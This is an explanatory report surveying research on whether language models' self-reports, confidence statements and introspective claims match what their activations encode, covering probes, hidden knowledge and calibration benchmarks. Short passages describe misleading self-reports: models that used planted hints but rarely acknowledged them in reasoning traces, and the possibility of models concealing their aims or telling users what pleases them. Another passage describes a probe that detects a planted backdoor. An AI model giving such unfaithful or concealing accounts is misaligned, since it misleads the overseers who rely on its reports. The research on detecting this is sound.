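# Whether a language model's reports match what it knows, in private and in public

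## Internal states, reports and who reads them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Training on very large collections of writing leaves a great deal of factual information in its parameters, the fixed numbers that determine what the network does with its input. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Besides answering questions about the world, they produce self-reports, which are statements about themselves, such as that they are sure of an answer or that they reached a conclusion by a certain route. Developers and researchers would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model a question is much easier than analyzing its computation. Those who have the parameters can also check a model's self-reports more directly than a person's, because they can measure every number the network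 computes.

### How a model gets from text to text

The input first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information between positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, credit the MLPs with much of the retrieval of stored facts. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, the rule is

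hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The layers only ever add. At any depth the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the modules have written so far, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations, and "internal state" will mean activations from here on.

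After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. It then appends the token to the text and runs the computation again. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the program almost always draws the most probable token, and at higher values it draws unlikely tokens more often.

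Each answer is one sample from many possible ones, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Experimenters therefore sample repeatedly, but they can still miss answers the model could give. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Knowing Without Naming*, a study of word retrieval, that a word that appears in 10% of samples still has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 of them.

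A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a vector of a model's activations rather than from its text. Researchers fit it on examples whose property they already know and test it on new ones. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a planted backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. Scores along the direction of that difference separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance).

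A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also pick up patterns unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one fitted on random labels. They also delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the information mattered, but Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output tells researchers little, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

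### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for a model to encode a fact and to know it, without requiring access to activations. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting close to the one in which it probably learned it. To test this, the researchers supply the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact would appear, and the model must either complete it or answer a question about the fact. A model knows a fact if it answers each of four questions correctly more often than not, with two differently worded questions in each direction. For example, a model may state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98%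 of the 2,150 facts tested but could not recall 25 to 33% unless they first wrote out some reasoning.

The result depends on how the question is asked, and this dependence seems to extend to the model's parameters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models use different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. It can still be useful to talk about a model's knowledge or beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well. Smolin and Wilder interpret that number as the model's degree of belief. It is estimated from many outputs, each of which is a noisy measurement of it.

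A model can know a word without being able to report that it knows it. Xia and colleagues gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. It also produced the word in 20 of 20 samples when the prompt said that the word begins with u, compared with none of 20 without that hint. The researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong and let it name the word, report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, or say that it did not know the word. It chose the last option. Xia and colleagues call this example unusually clean, but tip-of-the-tongue reports were also uninformative more generally. Models were about as likely to give one for words they could not recognise as for words they could (odds ratio 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to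 1.50).

Some researchers use a stricter notion called hidden knowledge. A model has this when a score computed from its activations picks out correct answers better than any score they tested that uses its output probabilities.

### Five ways a report can fail

The simplest fault is that the model does not encode the fact. Its answer is then a guess, however fluent, and a better question cannot draw out knowledge the model lacks.

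A model can also encode the fact and fail to retrieve it, as with "unilateralism". From outside, the wrong answer looks the same as a guess, but the difference shows when conditions change. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, writing out reasoning first recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. "I don't know" is a fair report when the fact is missing, but an inaccurate one when the model holds the fact and fails to retrieve it.

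The remaining faults concern the model's access to its own state, which it may lack entirely. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added vectors for pain, sadness and fear to the activations of small open models. A simple classifier that read the activations distinguished pain from sadness 98 to 100% of the time. But in 98.7 to 100% of trials, the models reported the same category with the vector as with the text alone. The vectors were easy to detect, yet they made almost no difference to what the models reported. The main exception was a faint effect in one condition, in which Llama signalled a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone had produced no such signal.

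Another possible cause of this silence is that the model has access to the state but does not report it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) offers a way to tell the two causes apart. It studies models that take images as well as text and often fail to report a concept that experimenters have added to their activations. The researchers used half of the concepts to find a direction in the activations that leads from "no" answers towards "yes" answers, then pushed the model along it on the other half. With one wording of the prompt, this restored correct reports of the concept. The push carried no information about which concept was present, so the content must already have been available. With another wording, the push only made the model answer "yes" more often, without naming the right concept, so the case for hidden access is weak there. Training could also produce withholding. Barez and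 colleagues raise the possibility that a model rewarded for pleasing users will output the explanation that users like, or that a badly trained one will conceal its aims.

Finally, a model can report its state correctly by inferring it from its own text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them during the night, and correctly announces that they have a fever, as anyone else in the room could have done. The paper tested whether models could report their sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a factual, a neutral or a "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low"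 after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that read the same sentences judged no worse, and no model did better than chance. When a model was right, the style of the sentence had happened to fit the setting. Even these correct answers were not faithful reports, because a faithful report has to be both correct about the state and caused by it. A plausible report with no basis in the state it describes is a confabulation.

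People also confabulate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. It also cites later work in which people based their predictions of what they would remember on shallow cues such as familiarity. Psychologists learned from this to ask what else could have produced a report, and the same question is useful for models' reports.

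### Two meanings of "private"

A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to go by the person's face or words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce privileged access. By its definition, a model has privileged access to information if it can reliably recover that information because its internal states encode it, while an outside observer who has only the input and output texts cannot. Song and colleagues also require the model's method to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

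Any serious test of a model's self-knowledge compares the model with an outside observer, a condition that is easy to overlook. In one line of work that Singh and colleagues re-examined, experimenters computed labels from a model's activations and took the model's ability to predict them as evidence of self-knowledge. But classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, predicted the labels as well as the model did, so predicting them didn't require access to the model's internal states. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' forecasts of their own behaviour were no more accurate than their answers to the same questions about AI agents in general. In this report, introspection means a self-report that draws on privileged access; Singh and colleagues, among others, also require that the model represent its own state as such.

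"Private" can also describe who sees an output. A company may hide a model's working notes from its customers but let its own staff read them, and an experimenter may ask one model in a group conversation for an answer that the others never see. Whether an output is hidden is independent of whether it draws on information that only the model has. An outsider might be able to guess everything in a hidden note from the question, and an answer that everyone sees can depend on information that only the model has. This report uses "privileged access" only for a model's access to information that outsiders lack. A "private channel" is output that the user or the other models do not see but researchers or developers can read, and a "public channel" is output that the user or the group sees.

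| Channel | What it carries | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for possible next tokens | Researchers and developers |
| Sampled answer | Text from a random draw | The user, or the other models in a conversation |
| Stated confidence | Text such as "90% sure" | Whoever reads the answer; only researchers if they ask separately |
| Reasoning trace | Text that the model writes before its final answer | Researchers and developers; in some products also the user |
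| Separate private answer | A further answer outside the group conversation | Researchers |
| Confession | A separate output in which the model admits faults in its answer | Researchers and developers |
| Probe reading | A classifier's guess from the activations | Researchers who can read the activations |

Four of these can serve as private channels but are still text that the model generates: the stated confidence, the reasoning trace, the separate answer and the confession. The same network produces them by the same sampling as any public answer. Hiding the text removes one reason to slant it, the reaction of the user or the group, but does not tie it to the activations. All five faults can occur in a private channel. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which experimenters planted hints about the answer in a prompt, and models used the hints but acknowledged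 them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Probabilities and probe readings don't require the model to put a state into words, but they have errors of their own, and a probe can detect something other than what it was meant to find.

### Four questions for every experiment

The experiments in this field differ so much in design that their results are hard to set side by side. Four questions make the comparison possible:

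1. Which internal state does the report concern?
2. How do the researchers know that state independently of the report?
3. Who reads the report?
4. Which rival explanation have the researchers ruled out?

In the temperature study, the state was the sampling temperature, which the researchers knew because they had set it. Strictly, this setting belongs to the program around the network. It affects how tokens are drawn, so the network has only the chosen tokens to go by. The report went to whoever sent the prompt, so the channel was public. The experiment favoured the rival explanation that the model judges the style of its sentence.

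## Facts a model can recognise but does not produce

Qwen2.5-72B could pick "unilateralism" from four options but did not produce it from a definition. One word is weak evidence of how much more a model knows than it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Inside-Out*, using simple facts that link a subject to an object, such as the Empire State Building to New York City. They compared what a model's activations reveal about the right answer with what its output probabilities reveal.

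The researchers looked at how a model scores a whole set of candidate answers to each question. Grading a single sampled answer would not have been enough, partly because a model that answers "NYC" may still treat "New York City" as wrong.

### K, the share of pairs in the right order

Suppose a question q has several candidate answers, some correct and some wrong but plausible. A scoring function S uses information from the model to give each candidate a number. Pair every correct answer a with every wrong answer b. Then

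K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of all pairs).

A tie between a correct answer and a wrong one counts as a failure. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, which the researchers treat as full knowledge of the fact. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording to save computation.

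Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, averaged over those facts,

K(internal score) > highest K(any external score) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that keeps chance differences from counting. In practice they required a difference significant at the 5% level. Nobody can test every possible external score, so they tried three:

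- The generation probability is the chance that the model would write exactly this answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- The length-normalised probability is the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long.
- P(True) comes from a separate prompt, which presents the question with one candidate and asks whether the candidate is correct. The score is the probability of the option that stands for "correct".

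They left out confidence stated in words, which had done poorly in early tests. The three numbers are still "external" only in the sense that researchers and developers can read them, since chat users don't see them.

The internal score was the output of a linear probe. The researchers ran the model on a question followed by a candidate answer, took its activations, and trained the probe to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

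The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The roughly 1,700 questions asked who is married to a person, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Such questions have a single clear answer and are hard to guess, whereas a question about a capital city has only about 200 possible answers. For each question, the model produced one answer by always taking the most probable token, then 1,000 more by sampling at temperature 1. A different model compared these answers with the one in Wikidata, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. For 64% of questions, the Wikidata answer did not appear among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

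### A bus that shares its name with an engine

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Generation probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
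|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last of all six answers, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces the total to two. P(True) orders five pairs correctly, because "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties do not count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, since the lower of its scores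 for the two correct answers is 0.080 and its highest score for a wrong answer is 0.065.

The probe's 8/8 score measures only how well it ranked the answers. Both correct answers scored below 0.5, so someone using the probe to judge each answer separately, with the usual cut-off, would have rejected all six candidates.

### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and each difference was significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms, so if the best external K were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

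P(True) was the best external score in every combination. Llama's gap is small because P(True) did well there, while the two scores based on generation trailed the probe by much more. These models can therefore recognise some correct answers when shown them, even though they fail to produce them. By the definition above, this knowledge is not hidden, because P(True) is an external score.

Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for answers that the probe ranked first but the model never wrote. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the database answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. The stricter figure, 7.2%, covers only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording, the database answer had a generation probability below 0.01, and K was 1. This excludes the Volvo question, because Gemma sampled "Volvo", though never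 "Volvo Buses". The probability condition probably excludes very few questions, because an answer with a 1% chance per draw has only about a 0.004% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws.

Taking more samples would have been unlikely to produce these answers. When Mistral was asked about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability that the samples covered.

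The probe was less impressive as a way of getting right answers. When the researchers used it to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. The samples contained at least one correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so the probe ranked a wrong answer first in nearly half of those cases. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the database answer wherever it was missing. This helps measure what the model fails to produce, but it can't be used to find answers because someone must already know the answer to add it.

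### Could the probe supply the knowledge itself?

The internal state in this experiment is whatever in the activations favours correct answers, and only the probe measures it. The researchers know independently which answers are true, but they have no other way to check what the activations contain. The probe's training therefore matters, because a classifier trained on labelled facts might learn some facts itself instead of detecting them in the activations.

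The probe is unlikely to have memorised the answers. None of its 2,000 training questions appeared in the test, and for marriages the researchers also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, a few thousand in all, and cannot use them to look up who wrote a book that was not in its training data. Halving the training data made almost no difference to the probe's performance.

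The researchers trained the probe on pairs of correct and wrong answers that the model had given to the same question, with the wrong answer sampled at a higher temperature. If the correct answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it could not, the probe could have learned to detect familiar subjects, which would not have helped it choose between "Volvo" and "BMW".

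A probe is usually compared with one fitted on random labels. Barez and colleagues use the term selectivity for the accuracy on the true labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. This comparison can identify a probe that could fit anything, but not one that relies on a real pattern in the text that is largely unrelated to the model's knowledge.

In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do, so choosing answers that repeat a word from the question would also score 8/8, without a model. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the database answer, but "Volvo Buses" passes that filter because only half of it appears in the question. Shared words should help less on questions about authors, but they could help on questions about spouses, who often have the same surname. There is no evidence that the probe used this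 rule. A baseline using only the text would have measured how well such rules score.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applies that kind of control to a logic task. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a list of premises and a conclusion and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. A probe on the activations separated the two with an AUC of 0.962, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed the premises, the AUC was still 0.817, so much of the signal came from the wording of the conclusion. For invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The activations did carry information about the logic, but the AUC of 0.962 overstated how much.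 The matching test for facts would be to hide the question and score the candidate answers again.

A probe may also detect a real feature of the activations other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports experiments that corrupted activations at different layers to see which ones an answer depended on. Correct answers depended on much the same components as wrong answers that models produced because they associated them with the subject. The paper concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. For the Volvo question, the wrong answer associated with the subject was "BMW", which the probe ranked second from last. At least in this case, comparing candidate answers to the same question seems to pick up more than recall.

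Questions that a model could not have learned to answer provide another check. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, to separate facts the models had seen from events after their release. Linear probes on the largest model scored 71% and 78% on two sets of questions from the training text, but about 51% on both sets about later events. If the facts came from the probe rather than the model, accuracy should not have dropped this much. However, the probe reached 70% on one of the later sets when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers had also kept only those later questions that the models consistently got wrong in open-ended form.

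The probe in *Inside-Out* probably reads information that the model supplies, though some of its lead may come from cues in the wording. Even a good probe does not establish privileged access, because another model's activations might rank the same answers just as well. A later section covers that comparison.

### Could a better output score close the gap?

The definition of hidden knowledge refers to every external score, but the experiment covers only three. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on the gap for this probe. Testing more external scores could only narrow the gap, although a better probe could widen it.

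In the logic experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe tested on forms of argument absent from its training data reached an AUC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's scores for the tokens "YES" and "NO" reached 0.887 without any training or access to activations. The model answers "yes" whenever this difference is positive, and it was positive every time, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

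That conclusion does not directly apply to *Inside-Out*. K compares candidates with one another, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it, and a badly placed cut-off cannot lower it. P(True) also ranks candidates in the same order as the difference between its two options' scores. The remaining gap between P(True) and the probe must therefore have another source.

One possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. The P(True) prompt asked for the letter "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it was not. In the logic experiment, when "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. The effect cannot have been that large in *Inside-Out*, where P(True) was the strongest external score, but a single prompt does not show the best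 that P(True) can do.

The comparison was also uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no training, even though the definition would allow a classifier trained on output probabilities. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, trained such classifiers for models that take images as well as text. They asked, for example, whether a picture contained a blue sphere, then tried to predict other things about the picture from the final token scores. The scores for "yes" and "no" alone mainly revealed what affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Classifiers given more of the highest scores could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. The activations still did better overall and revealed nearly everything in the scene. A trained output score might therefore recover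 part of the 40%, but the image experiments suggest it would probably not recover all of it.

### What happens in larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because each question required a thousand answers. In most of the other experiments that compare models of different sizes, the gap between what a model recognises and what it produces shrinks as models get larger but does not close.

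In the logic task, the probe's lead over the YES–NO difference fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what open models know about mythology, found smaller gaps in the larger models of all five families it could compare. The gaps were still wide in the larger models. From the smallest to the largest Llama 3 model tested, the probe's score rose from 0.79 to 0.88, while the score for the models' answers rose from 0.09 to 0.25. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a gap of 9.6% for Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

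The gap between recognising and producing a fact seems to be largest for rare facts. Ye and colleagues looked at subjects that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. Probes separated these facts with a score of 84%, while the models expressed them only 54% of the time. This gap also narrowed as models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The two percentages measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the models recognise but do not produce.

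All of these models are small by current standards. The trend suggests that the largest current models have less hidden knowledge, so there is no reason to assume the 40% figure applies to them.

### Encoding and recall, measured from behaviour

Outsiders cannot probe the strongest commercial models because the companies do not release the parameters. Calderon and colleagues needed only text to distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each fact. Two test encoding with the help of the Wikipedia passage, four test knowledge without it, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

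A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, are correct. The researchers always measured encoding without letting the model reason first, since it might otherwise work out a fact that it had not stored. They measured knowledge both with and without reasoning. They applied this to 13 models from the Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 families, and four of these show the range:

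| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not known | Known only with reasoning | Known directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

(The rows fall slightly short of 100% because of rounding and a few facts that a model got right with reasoning but did not seem to encode.)

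Larger models in the Gemma family encode far more facts than smaller ones, but they have difficulty recalling many of the additional facts. A fact's popularity affects recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-read pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

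Reverse questions produced the clearest case of recognition without production. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. When models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The models could recognise the link between the two entities in both directions and had trouble only generating the name.

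The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two encoding questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four knowledge questions. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.9 would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, which is close to the results for the best models. But real answers about the same fact are not independent, and chance alone would not concentrate failures on obscure facts and reverse questions. The gap is real, but a more lenient test of knowledge would make it look smaller.

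Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, though this range applies only to models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. In most of these models, reasoning also made correct answers more consistent, which suggests that it did more than vary the answers until some happened to be right. When the researchers prompted the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason, to think step by step, the models became more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so consistently. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. They think it is less likely that the model works out the answer from other facts, because each question needs only one fact, but they do not rule this out.

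These results weaken the case for calling such knowledge "hidden". The models in *Inside-Out* were told to reply with the answer alone, so they could not reason first, and they had no article text to help them recall it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems reachable only through activations. If so, a fact would be hidden only under one way of asking, and someone with no access to a model's activations could still find it by supplying some context or letting the model reason. This has not been tested on the answers that Gemma, Llama and Mistral never wrote in 1,000 attempts, because the two studies used different models and different facts. To settle it, researchers would need to ask those same questions with added context or reasoning and see how many of the missing answers appear.

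## Asking a model whether it knows the answer

Calderon and colleagues already had the answers, so they could tell whether a model lacked a fact or had failed to recall it. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't have the answer, so the obvious check is to ask the model whether it knows. The model may reply with a plain "I don't know" or a figure such as "80% sure". Both are self-reports about what the model knows, and researchers can test them by checking whether the model answers correctly.

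### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, given only the question. The paper also studies P(True), the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct.

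For each trivia question, the researchers first sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the label. The best prediction for such a question is two thirds, the share of correct samples. Knowing an answer here means getting it right on a random draw, which can also happen by luck. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks numbers at random.

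The researchers also trained the model to state its estimate in text, as a percentage, when asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?" They dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gain. P(IK) is therefore closer to a probe reading than to a self-report in text, although the training changed the model itself as well as adding a component to read it.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. When a question the model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, the first had the higher P(IK) in 86% of pairs. Performance on other tasks was uneven. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 93% for arithmetic but only 61% for supplying the last word of a passage, where P(IK) was low in almost every case. Adding examples of that task to the training raised its figure to 85%.

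P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though the training had used only bare questions. So P(IK) estimates whether the model can answer from everything available to it, including the prompt. It may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general, a rival explanation that the next section discusses.

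### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two easily confused properties of a confidence score. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% for each right answer and 60% for each wrong one.

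| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 84.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.215 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. For model B, it is 0.7 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0| = 0.215. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

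Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so even a user who knows its record can't tell which 30 answers to distrust. A model could produce that number from its average score alone, without any information about the question at hand. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting on its own state. Model B is overconfident, but a user who knows its record can trust the answers at 95% and throw out those at 60%. Discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, is better evidence, though a model could also achieve it by recognising which questions look hard.

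Some training damages calibration in a way that is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues studied a model further trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. Its answer probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the order of the answer options.

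### Stated confidence in recent models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to give the probability that each of their answers was correct. Average confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern. Any confidence signal that follows accuracy only loosely would produce it, because accuracy would fall faster than confidence as questions get harder.

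To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true chance. Five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence when the true chance averaged 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% when it averaged 52.8%.

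The chat model Claude Haiku 3 was close to an overconfident version of model A. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with question difficulty (a slope of 0.996), as happens when a model's confidence barely changes with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of 0.092, so its confidence followed difficulty closely. However, this test provides little evidence about self-knowledge, because anyone with a life table could work out the right confidence.

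*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than this baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals. The wide spread of scores across the 15 models is better evidence that accuracy and good confidence reports do not always go together.

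The models had no way of knowing the answers to some questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. They tended to put their chance of being right on these at 25%, even though they guessed right far more often. They seem to have recognised the type of question and given the conventional figure for a blind guess, without using whatever made their guesses better than chance.

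One frontier model was badly calibrated on research problems but still had some discrimination. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed five with a faulty or unclear formulation and eight that already had a solution, including two that the model had solved while preparing the list. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%).

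| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem. They still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, though that figure rests on only nine successes, some of which used the same argument. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% would have found four of the nine solutions. The way problems were selected probably explains part of the overconfidence, since a problem was more likely to make the list if the model overestimated the chance of solving it. Khaitan and colleagues attribute other misses to the model treating a plausible first step as a full proof.

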